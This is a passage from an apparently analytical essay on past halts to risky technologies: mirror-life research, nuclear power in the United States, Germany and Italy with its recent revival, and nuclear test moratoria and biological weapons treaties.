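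The safety of editing embryos has become easier to study but remains an open question. In 2020 researchers at Columbia University found that cutting an embryo's DNA with CRISPR often made its cells lose part or all of a chromosome. Base editing, a newer method, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. A laboratory at the University of Cambridge is using it on embryos, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) describes the editing of human embryos at the single-cell stage. Better safety results would satisfy only one of the conditions set in 2015, because people would still disagree about which traits parents may change even if the method were perfectly safe.

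### The warning against mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might barely react to it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it either. If it found enough nutrients it could digest, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

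In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* and a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless new evidence showed that the danger was not serious. Some of them had once wanted to build such cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up work towards one. John Glass, another of the 38, calls mirror life "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026).

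This pause is unusually early. Scientists might be able to make mirror life in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), so hardly anyone has a career or a product to lose. More would be lost if restrictions reached research that is already useful. Chemists make small mirror-image molecules as possible drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. Some want to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for assembling proteins, which could make larger mirror-image molecules cheaply. A mirror ribosome would also be a major step towards a mirror cell, and scientists disagree about whether to forbid building one.

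The danger is also unusually hard to test. Researchers can check how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, but testing the whole organism directly would require building it. At Asilomar, scientists could partly solve Kourilsky's problem by starting with weakened bacteria and watching what happened. The 2024 warning casts doubt on whether scientists could weaken a mirror bacterium reliably enough, since a mutation or deliberate misuse might undo the safeguards.

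Institutions have nevertheless responded quickly. Scientists discussed which research should be off limits at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. The American policy of July 2026 forbids federal funding for creating mirror organisms, though only in a footnote. As Huxiu points out, no government has yet passed a law against the research itself.

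## Nuclear power: a technology halted in some countries

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear plants would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. Their share reached about 20 percent in the late 1980s and has stayed near that level. Apart from two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, American companies have not finished any reactor they started building after 1978. Germany went further and closed working reactors, while France, South Korea and China built many. Biologists paused genetic engineering before it became a business, but nuclear power was already a large industry when these halts began.

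### A boom that ended before the accident

American utilities ordered many reactors in 1966 and 1967, and again in the early 1970s. In May 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission thought the country would probably have about 150,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, according to the magazine Resources. (A large reactor provides about 1,000 megawatts.) A later industry survey, also described in Resources, gave a figure of about 113,000. Actual capacity in 1980 was a little over 50,000 megawatts.

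Reactor orders peaked in 1973. Utilities announced plans for 15 more reactors in the first three months of 1974, but in 1975 and 1976 they cancelled nine more than they ordered. They cancelled another eight in 1977.

Slower growth in demand explains much of this. Electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year for decades, doubling about every ten years, and utilities had to order reactors nearly a decade ahead. But energy prices rose after the oil crisis of 1973, and a decade later Americans were using only about a quarter more electricity. Utilities that had prepared for twice the demand no longer needed many of their planned power stations, and they cancelled coal plants as well as reactors.

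Opposition was growing too. Local protests had stopped a reactor at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, as early as 1964. In 1971 a federal court ordered the commission to examine the environmental effects of each plant more thoroughly. A new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over safety regulation in 1975 and kept adding requirements, some of which applied to plants already under construction.

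### What Three Mile Island changed

On 28 March 1979, an equipment failure and operator errors caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that people nearby received an average radiation dose of 1.7 millirem, less than they would naturally receive in two days. The accident injured nobody, but it turned much of the public against nuclear power.

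The Three Mile Island accident may not explain everything that followed, since 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it (Hultman and Koomey 2013). Poberejsky and Gex reply that the later cancellations were more serious. Utilities had abandoned only three reactors during construction before the accident, but abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. Abandoning a half-built plant costs far more than cancelling a plan, so this is good evidence that something changed around 1979.

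Other conditions changed around the time of the accident. Banks' standard lending rate passed 20 percent in 1980, and a deep recession followed. Some utilities had also managed their projects badly. The Washington Public Power Supply System tried to build five reactors at two sites using three different designs, finished only one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

Poberejsky and Gex estimate that the United States would now have about 200 more reactors if the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had not happened. They compared the country with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other countries whose nuclear industries had grown like the American one before 1979. This method counts any later difference as an effect of the accident, even if slow growth in electricity demand or expensive loans caused it. Their model also implies that American reactors would be about three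 times as powerful as they are, and no country has come close to building reactors that large. The accident probably deepened and prolonged a decline that had already begun.

It did not close most existing plants. Utilities completed about 50 reactors after 1979 and learned to run reactors better, raising average output from about 60 percent of the maximum until 1985 to 90 percent by 2000. Even the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and weak growth in demand among the reasons for recent closures like this one.

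Construction of the two new Vogtle reactors began in 2013. They entered service in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. The owners of a similar project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while many later ones took 150 to 200. Researchers usually compare plants by overnight cost, which excludes interest, as if the plant were built overnight. In 2010 dollars, overnight costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive later plants.

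This is the opposite of a normal learning curve, in which a technology becomes cheaper as people build more of it. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time total capacity doubles. If cost is proportional to capacity raised to the power −b, then:

learning rate = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) calculated a learning rate of −115 percent from data on 107 American plants, meaning that each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost by 2.15. To check whether costs had fallen for particular designs, they looked separately at the four that American companies had built most. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

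The team then divided the cost of one standard design into 61 items and compared each item's cost in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. The reactor itself had hardly changed, but planning, checking and managing the work took far more people.

To see how much of this came from safety rules, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its design stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, yet over that time workers became about 40 percent slower at installing steel and about 50 percent slower at installing concrete. Interviews from the period suggest that workers lost three quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor organisation, such as waiting for materials and tools or finding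 another crew in the way. The St Lucie 2 reactor in Florida took only six years to build in this period, so a well-managed project could still be finished quickly.

Between 1976 and 2017, the cost of a reactor's containment building more than doubled. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 percent of the rise to safety inspections and similar interference with construction, and another 30 percent to changes in design and quality control methods. They attribute most of the rest to worsening performance that no rule directly required.

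These shares depend on the researchers' judgement, because there are no records of why a particular crew slowed down. The building's direct construction costs were also only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. Rules can do damage beyond the inspections themselves. A 1988 cost review for the US Department of Energy attributed repeated redesigns, rebuilding and low morale to frequent new requirements. The 30 percent for direct interference is therefore better understood as a minimum for the effect of regulation.

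Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the case study for AI Impacts, mostly blames regulation. He notes that reactors started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those started in the 1960s, and considers rule changes during construction especially harmful. He is unsure whether opponents deliberately used the rules to stop nuclear power or whether the NRC had little reason to keep costs down.

Delays also increased interest costs. If a company spends money evenly over five years at 10 percent interest, the interest adds about 28 percent to the overnight cost. Over twelve years it adds about 87 percent. New rules, bad management and high interest rates therefore made one another's effects worse, so adding up a separate share for each cannot fully describe what happened.

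### The dispute over Lovering's data

Before 2016, most studies of nuclear construction costs covered only the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s. That year, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors built worldwide. According to the Breakthrough Institute's summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, they found that costs had risen unusually sharply in the United States and fallen continuously in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

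Two groups of critics objected. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) noted that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had fallen in the modern era. The Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and nobody had independently audited them. The French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs.

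The other group, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, found in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* that the paper they were criticizing gave four different totals for the number of Korean reactors, between 24 and 28. They suspected that some of its costs were estimates for unfinished plants. They also objected that it left out interest, which on average made up 46 percent of the upfront cost of an American reactor. Earlier research by some of the same critics had found that nuclear projects exceeded their budgets by 117 percent on average, compared with 13 percent for coal, gas and similar plants and 8 percent for wind farms.

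In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that interest rates and loan terms vary so much between countries and periods that they hide what happened to construction itself. They also accused the critics of confusing a project that exceeds its budget with a technology that grows more expensive over time. In *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering* (Reimers, 2016), Lovering said that American overnight costs had risen even after allowing for longer construction.

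Overnight costs, which exclude interest, are a sensible way to study what went wrong during construction. But utilities have to pay that interest, so overnight costs understate how risky a new reactor looked to the people financing it. In 2016, one unaudited Korean record was also weak evidence that rising costs were avoidable.

### France, South Korea and China

France built far more reactors than its size would suggest. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a huge building programme in 1974 without a parliamentary debate, and by 1989 nuclear plants supplied 75 percent of French electricity. One state-owned utility, EDF, built long series of similar reactors. According to Lovering, the similarity helped when the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to new safety demands, because engineers could use a small set of solutions at every plant. After Three Mile Island, American engineers had to devise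 different changes for almost every plant.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* that even French costs at least doubled between the 1960s and 2000s, while American costs rose about tenfold. They attribute part of the French increase to the country's move in the 1980s from a proven American design to larger, more complex reactors of its own.

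South Korea skipped the experimental stage by importing large foreign reactors, and later developed its own design. A single company designs, builds and runs its plants. In Lovering's data, costs fell by half after the first reactor of 1971, but Gilbert and colleagues point out that they started high. Recent Korean reactors, at around $2,000 per kilowatt, cost at least as much as many that other countries began in the 1970s. A scandal over counterfeit parts in 2013 raised doubts about how carefully the industry checked its suppliers.

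China is a second example of falling costs. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since. The main reason for the fall was that Chinese factories gradually learned to make parts the country had imported, some of them for half the price. Cheap state loans and stable rules also helped. Independent audits are as scarce as in South Korea, but builders usually finish a reactor in five or six years, which is easy to verify and fits the cost figures.

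These countries had steady orders, repeated designs and governments that wanted the plants finished. The American industry lacked all three by the late 1970s, so the technology itself did not make its rising costs inevitable.

### What a lost learning curve might have cost

*Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (Lang, 2017) uses Lovering's data to estimate what the world lost when costs began to rise. American costs fell by 23 percent with each doubling of world capacity until about 1967, then rose by 94 percent per doubling. By 2015 world capacity, counted from the start of construction, had grown from 32 to 497 gigawatts, or almost four doublings. At the earlier rate, American costs would have fallen by nearly two thirds (0.77⁴ ≈ 0.35), to $349 per kilowatt.

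Lang then supposed that construction had also kept accelerating as it did from 1960 to 1976. By 2015, the extra reactors would have produced 186,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in place of coal and gas. One TWh powers roughly 100,000 American homes for a year. Replacing that coal and gas would have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths, mostly from air pollution.

That figure is much too uncertain to measure what was lost because of the halt. The early trend comes largely from small demonstration plants and from reactors that manufacturers sold at fixed prices, often at a loss. Koomey and colleagues had already warned that such plants are a poor guide to the cost of large modern ones. American coal plants also became more expensive after the late 1960s, though by much less, so not all of the reversal was specific to nuclear power. Lang also admits that replacing so much coal and gas was unlikely.

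In Lang's more modest scenario, the world adds 30 gigawatts of nuclear capacity a year from 1985, about the rate it had just achieved. That would have replaced 69,000 TWh of coal power. Lang assumes that coal causes 60 deaths per TWh, so the added reactors would have prevented over 4 million deaths. At the rate in Heninger's case study, 25 deaths per TWh, they would have prevented about 1.7 million. Even the lower estimate assumes that countries would have wanted that many reactors.

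Heninger made a separate estimate for the United States. If a fifth of its electricity, about 800 TWh a year, came from new reactors instead of coal, the country would avoid about 20,000 deaths a year and save $16 billion. If the reactors replaced gas, they would prevent about 2,000 deaths and save almost nothing on electricity. The calculation assumes that American companies could build reactors as cheaply as South Korean companies. Coal's share of American electricity has fallen by more than half since 2010, so the lower estimate of deaths is now more accurate.

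It is also unclear how strongly utilities were tempted to build reactors. AI Impacts notes that much of the benefit of nuclear power is better public health, which no company can charge for. A utility that chose cheap gas over an expensive reactor was mostly following its own interests.

### Germany's phase-out, 2000–2023

In Germany, politicians decided to close reactors that were already running. The anti-nuclear movement there grew out of protests at Wyhl, a village in the south-west where demonstrators occupied the site of a planned reactor in 1975. The movement helped create the Green Party, which joined a national government led by the Social Democrats in 1998.

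In June 2000 the German government agreed with the utilities that each reactor could generate a fixed amount of electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years, and then had to close. Companies could transfer unused allowances to newer reactors. A 2002 law made the agreement binding and banned new plants, although nobody had started building one since 1982. Two older reactors closed in 2003 and 2005, leaving 17.

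Angela Merkel's government changed course in 2010 and extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. Merkel suspended the extensions three days later and ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down. Investigators had not yet established why Fukushima had failed when the Onagawa plant, which had a taller sea wall, had survived waves of similar height. That summer the German parliament voted to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022.

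The decision looks less sudden compared with the agreement of 2000, under which the last reactors would have closed at about the same time. Merkel had mostly restored her predecessors' plan, though she closed the older reactors sooner. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation for reversing the extensions.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany lost much of its gas supply. The government let the last three reactors, which supplied about 6 percent of the country's electricity that year, run through the winter. They closed on 15 April 2023.

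### How many people died because of the closures

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated what would have happened if the closed reactors had kept running. They trained a machine-learning model on detailed records of power plants, demand, weather and prices to predict how much each plant would generate in given conditions. They needed the model because a simple comparison of the years before and after 2011 would also have captured changes in wind and solar power, fuel prices and demand. The data ran from 2011 to 2017, according to Merrifield (2020), a former American nuclear regulator who described the study to Congress.

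The researchers then used the model to predict how much each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had been running. They compared this with the output under the closures and found that German coal plants and imports had replaced most of the nuclear power. They calculated the extra pollution from each plant, traced where it spread, and estimated how many more people would die from breathing it.

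AI Impacts reports that closing about half of Germany's reactors led to about 1,100 more deaths from air pollution each year, raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, and caused $1.8 billion of damage from extra carbon dioxide. Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste brought benefits worth $0.2 billion. Jarvis and colleagues' 2019 working paper put the overall cost at about $12 billion a year, which implies a value of roughly $8 million for each life. Their published 2022 version gave a lower range of €3 to €8 billion.

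Defenders of the phase-out reply that renewable energy more than replaced the reactors. Between 2010 and 2022, annual nuclear output fell by about 105 TWh, renewable output rose by about 150 TWh, and coal output fell by about 80 TWh. But if the reactors had stayed open, the new wind and solar power could have replaced more coal.

The reply is stronger if the phase-out caused Germany to build more renewables. The economist Claudia Kemfert argues that nuclear plants hold back wind and solar power. The coalition that negotiated the phase-out also passed Germany's main renewable energy law in 2000, and its supporters saw the two as parts of one policy. From 2010 to 2017, nuclear output fell by about 65 TWh while renewable output rose by about 110 TWh, so the closures would have to have caused nearly 60 percent of that growth to cancel out the loss. That seems unlikely, since renewables were already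 growing fast before Fukushima. A smaller effect is quite plausible, and it would mean that the closures caused fewer than 1,100 deaths a year.

Defenders also argue that the study undervalues protection against a disaster. When the last reactors closed, the environment minister, Steffi Lemke, said Germany had become safer. Gilbert and colleagues cite research estimating that Fukushima cost $166 billion and that there is an even chance of another accident at least that large somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. There are around 440 reactors worldwide, so the expected loss from ten average ones would be about $17 million to $44 million a year. Even if an accident in densely populated Germany cost ten times as much as Fukushima, the expected loss would be well below $1 billion a year.

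Comparing deaths leads to the same conclusion. Japan has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima, and officials have linked more than 2,000 others to the evacuation and its aftermath. The extra air pollution in Germany, at 1,100 deaths a year, would exceed that toll in about two years. Some people may reasonably prefer a steady, familiar danger to a small chance of having to abandon a region, even if it kills more people.

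A better defence is that Germany could have closed its coal plants faster, since no law required it to replace reactors with coal. In the year the last three reactors closed, coal generation fell sharply because demand was weak and the country imported more electricity. Critics who had expected the closures to make coal use surge were wrong, although keeping the reactors would probably have reduced coal use further.

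### Italy's two referendums

Italy stopped using nuclear power much earlier. In November 1987, the year after Chernobyl, between 70 and 80 percent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on three technical questions, such as whether the state could overrule local authorities when choosing sites. None of the questions was directly about closing the existing plants, but the government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and all four plants had closed by 1990.

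An Italian government elected in 2008 called abandoning nuclear power a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and it planned new reactors. A referendum on the plan took place three months after Fukushima, and 94 percent of voters rejected it. Both this vote and the earlier one followed a foreign disaster, so it is hard to know how Italians would have decided at a calmer time.

### The revival of 2025 and 2026

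Several governments that halted nuclear power have recently moved to allow it again. In May 2025 the Belgian parliament repealed a 2003 law that required the country to phase out nuclear power. Italy's government approved a bill that year to let reactors return, and the Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on new ones. In January 2026 the governor of Illinois, the American state with the most reactors, signed a law ending its 1987 moratorium on large new plants. Taiwan, by contrast, closed its last reactor in May 2025. Most voters in a referendum that August wanted to restart it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

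Japan has gone furthest in restarting reactors. It had 54 before the Fukushima accident and ran none from September 2013 to August 2015. By the end of 2024 it had restarted 14, and in January 2026 the owner of the Fukushima plant restarted one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. In 2025, US regulators cleared the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had closed three years earlier, to receive fuel and prepare to run again.

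Data centres for AI are an important reason for the American revival. Constellation Energy plans to reopen the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island and sell all its electricity to Microsoft, according to C3 News Magazine, while Amazon is investing in small modular reactors, which could be partly built in factories. According to a JPMorgan report described in *The axis of US decline*, demand from data centres makes these smaller reactors more attractive to investors. This demand removes an old obstacle, since slow growth in electricity demand helped end the nuclear boom of the 1970s.

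Cost remains a larger obstacle. The American government wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that delays and overspending have ended earlier revivals. Restarting an old reactor is weak evidence that companies can build new ones cheaply, because construction accounts for most of a plant's cost.

The government is also trying to speed up licensing and to revise radiation limits that it considers too strict. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) warns that this weakens safety for the sake of the AI race, and objects to plans to use generative AI in preparing licence applications. Faster licensing could shorten projects, but if Eash-Gates and colleagues are roughly right, much of the cost problem would remain, because so much time is lost on building sites.

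### What stopped, and whether the danger fell

| Country | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Starting reactors that companies went on to finish | 1978 to 2013 |
| Germany | Starting new reactors, then running existing ones | Since 1982 and since April 2023 |
| Italy | All nuclear generation | Since 1990 |
| Japan | All nuclear generation | September 2013 to August 2015; partly restored since |

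Countries that gave up nuclear power did little to stop others from using it, and the worldwide industry stalled but did not shut down. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* counts 420 operating reactors in 1989 and 443 thirty years later. World nuclear output reached a record in 2024, according to The B1M, largely because of construction in China.

The halts reduced the chance of a nuclear accident in the countries that imposed them and left less radioactive waste to store. Whether they reduced the total danger depends on what replaced the reactors. Heninger's case study gives about 25 deaths per TWh for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, with most of the nuclear deaths coming from the Fukushima evacuation. Nuclear power can also help a country acquire nuclear weapons, but that explains little about the halts in Germany and Italy, which had renounced such weapons, or in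 the United States, which already had thousands.

Germany's nuclear closures very probably increased the overall danger to life during the 2010s. If the extra pollution killed 1,100 people a year, the closures would have had to prevent one accident that killed 10,000 people about every nine years to save lives overall.

The American case is less certain, because utilities gave up many reactors partly for lack of demand. The 32 reactors they abandoned during construction between 1980 and 1984 could have generated roughly 210 TWh a year. That output would have prevented about 5,000 deaths a year if all of it had replaced coal, or about 600 if it had replaced gas.

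## Nuclear tests and biological weapons: limits between rival states

When Germany closed its reactors, it mattered little to Germans whether France did the same, but if only one country stops developing a weapon, its rival may end up stronger. Rival states have nevertheless accepted some limits. North Korea is the only country that has openly exploded a nuclear device since 1998. But the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

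### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, proposed international control of atomic energy. Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote most of the plan. They thought inspections alone could not stop governments from diverting material to bombs, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that no country would hold them all if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process.

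President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the committee had left out penalties so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted that violators be punished without fail and that no country be able to veto the punishment in the Security Council. Five days after Baruch's speech in June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. That December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go further without Soviet consent.

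The argument about the veto was partly a distraction. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that war was the only real sanction against a great power, whatever the voting rules. The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources first, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Gromyko's order had the opposite fault, since the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

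Inspections were a problem whichever step came first. Visits thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet plants to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have made much difference. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials saw little urgency because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

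Hatz describes research that contrasts this failure with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aimed to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. In that account, the superpowers could agree on the treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other. A freeze in 1946 would have left only one side with bombs.

### A moratorium without a treaty, 1958–1961

A ban on testing required much less than the Baruch Plan, because no state had to give up a weapon. It also had more public support. Fallout from the Castle Bravo test in 1954 had made testing a health issue, and scientists soon found radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth.

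On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one, so American officials dismissed the announcement as propaganda. But President Eisenhower agreed that experts from both sides should study whether a ban could be verified. Meeting in Geneva that summer, they proposed about 170 monitoring stations on land and ten on ships. Tests in the air were fairly easy to detect from their fallout and pressure waves, but underground tests were harder because they resemble earthquakes. The experts thought the network could identify most underground explosions above 5 kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. But each year 20 to 100 earthquakes of that size would also look suspicious enough to need an inspection.

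Eisenhower then offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin, and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried to test before the deadline. The United States carried out 37 tests in seven weeks, and the Soviet Union, which had resumed testing that autumn, exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. Then all three stopped without signing an agreement, each refraining as long as the others did.

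The scientific basis for a treaty soon weakened. American data from the last tests suggested that the Geneva network would work well only above about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that an explosion in a huge underground chamber might look 300 times smaller than it was. That was too pessimistic, as the largest reduction on record is a factor of 70 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). But in 1959 nobody had tried the method, and opponents of a ban could argue that the Soviet Union would cheat.

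The negotiators ended up bargaining over the number of inspections. The Americans wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets, who regarded inspectors as spies, offered three. Neither figure had much scientific basis.

In December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. It carried out no full tests, though scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which officials considered too small to count as tests. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

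Premier Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists in July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, that nuclear tests would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would help the Americans more than the Soviet Union. The Soviet government announced its decision at the end of August and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at around 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric tests the next spring. Countries carried out a total of 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

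No good evidence has emerged that the Soviet Union secretly exploded a full-scale bomb during the 34 months of the moratorium, though many Americans remembered this as Soviet cheating. It secretly prepared to resume testing and then openly left the moratorium. Better seismographs would not have prevented that, because they can detect a test but not a decision to resume testing. The surprise put the United States at a disadvantage for some months because its own preparations had lapsed.

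### The Partial Test Ban of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a reason to try again. President Kennedy's negotiators reduced their demand to seven inspections a year, but Khrushchev would still accept only three. In July 1963 the negotiators avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory.

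The Partial Test Ban worked well as a public health measure, but it did little to limit the arms race. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China refused to sign, and kept testing there until 1974 and 1980 respectively. To win over the military, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before. The treaty may have made a complete ban harder to achieve, because much of the public lost interest once the fallout was gone.

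### Why the later halt has mostly held

In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally stopped nuclear testing. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after 18 months. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990, as its economy and political system were failing. Britain's last test was in 1991 and America's was in 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium that President George H. W. Bush had opposed. France carried out a final series in 1995 and 1996, although *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) includes it among the countries that have not tested since 1992. China also finished testing in 1996.

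That September President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans nuclear explosions of any size (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine ratifications are missing. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed the treaty, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

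Countries have mostly behaved as if the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force, partly because tests are now hard to hide. The treaty's organisation already runs 307 of 337 planned monitoring facilities (CTBTO, 2026). They measure vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. They can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield, and detected all six North Korean tests.

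The established nuclear powers also have less to gain from testing than they once did. The United States has carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, while China has carried out only 45 tests. The United States now maintains its warheads with computer simulations and experiments that cause no nuclear explosion. Experts quoted by Losey (2025) therefore expect that resumed American testing would backfire, because other countries would test too and could catch up. This gives the United States a selfish reason to preserve the halt.

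The exceptions support this explanation. The only countries that have tested since 1996 are India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, between 2006 and 2017. India had tested once before, and the other two never had. They did not yet have the proven weapons that let the older nuclear powers stop testing without losing much.

### The test ban in late 2026

The halt to nuclear testing is under more strain than at any time since the 1990s. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026 an American official accused Russia of conducting very small nuclear tests and China of exploding a device at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. China had allegedly muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber, the method that had worried American negotiators in 1959.

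The evidence against China is inconclusive. The CTBTO's instruments recorded two seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but both were far too weak to identify. Liang reports that Norwegian seismologists found a pattern that either an explosion or an earthquake could have caused. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* could neither support nor disprove the charge. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cites the CTBTO in its denial, but the CTBTO's failure to identify a test does not prove that none took place.

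Muffling works less well in rock like that at Lop Nur than in salt. Liang cites an American scientific review that put the reduction at a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-tonne explosion would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. The review also found that very small tests have limited military uses, but that larger tests that might still escape detection could help improve weapon designs. According to the US nuclear weapons agency, the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to learn how to detect muffled tests better (NNSA 2026).

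An inspection might have settled the argument, but the CTBT allows inspections only once it is in force, and evidence from 2020 is now harder to find. Arms control groups suggested voluntary measures at test sites in 2005, but some governments thought the idea premature, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to such visits. Yet in 2025 the United States was the only country to vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty.

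By November 2026 no country had openly resumed nuclear testing. Russia says it will respond if the United States or another signatory does, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported that Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, warned that month of a domino effect.

### A treaty without inspections

In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. American planners thought them slow and unpredictable, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet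 Union had a veto.

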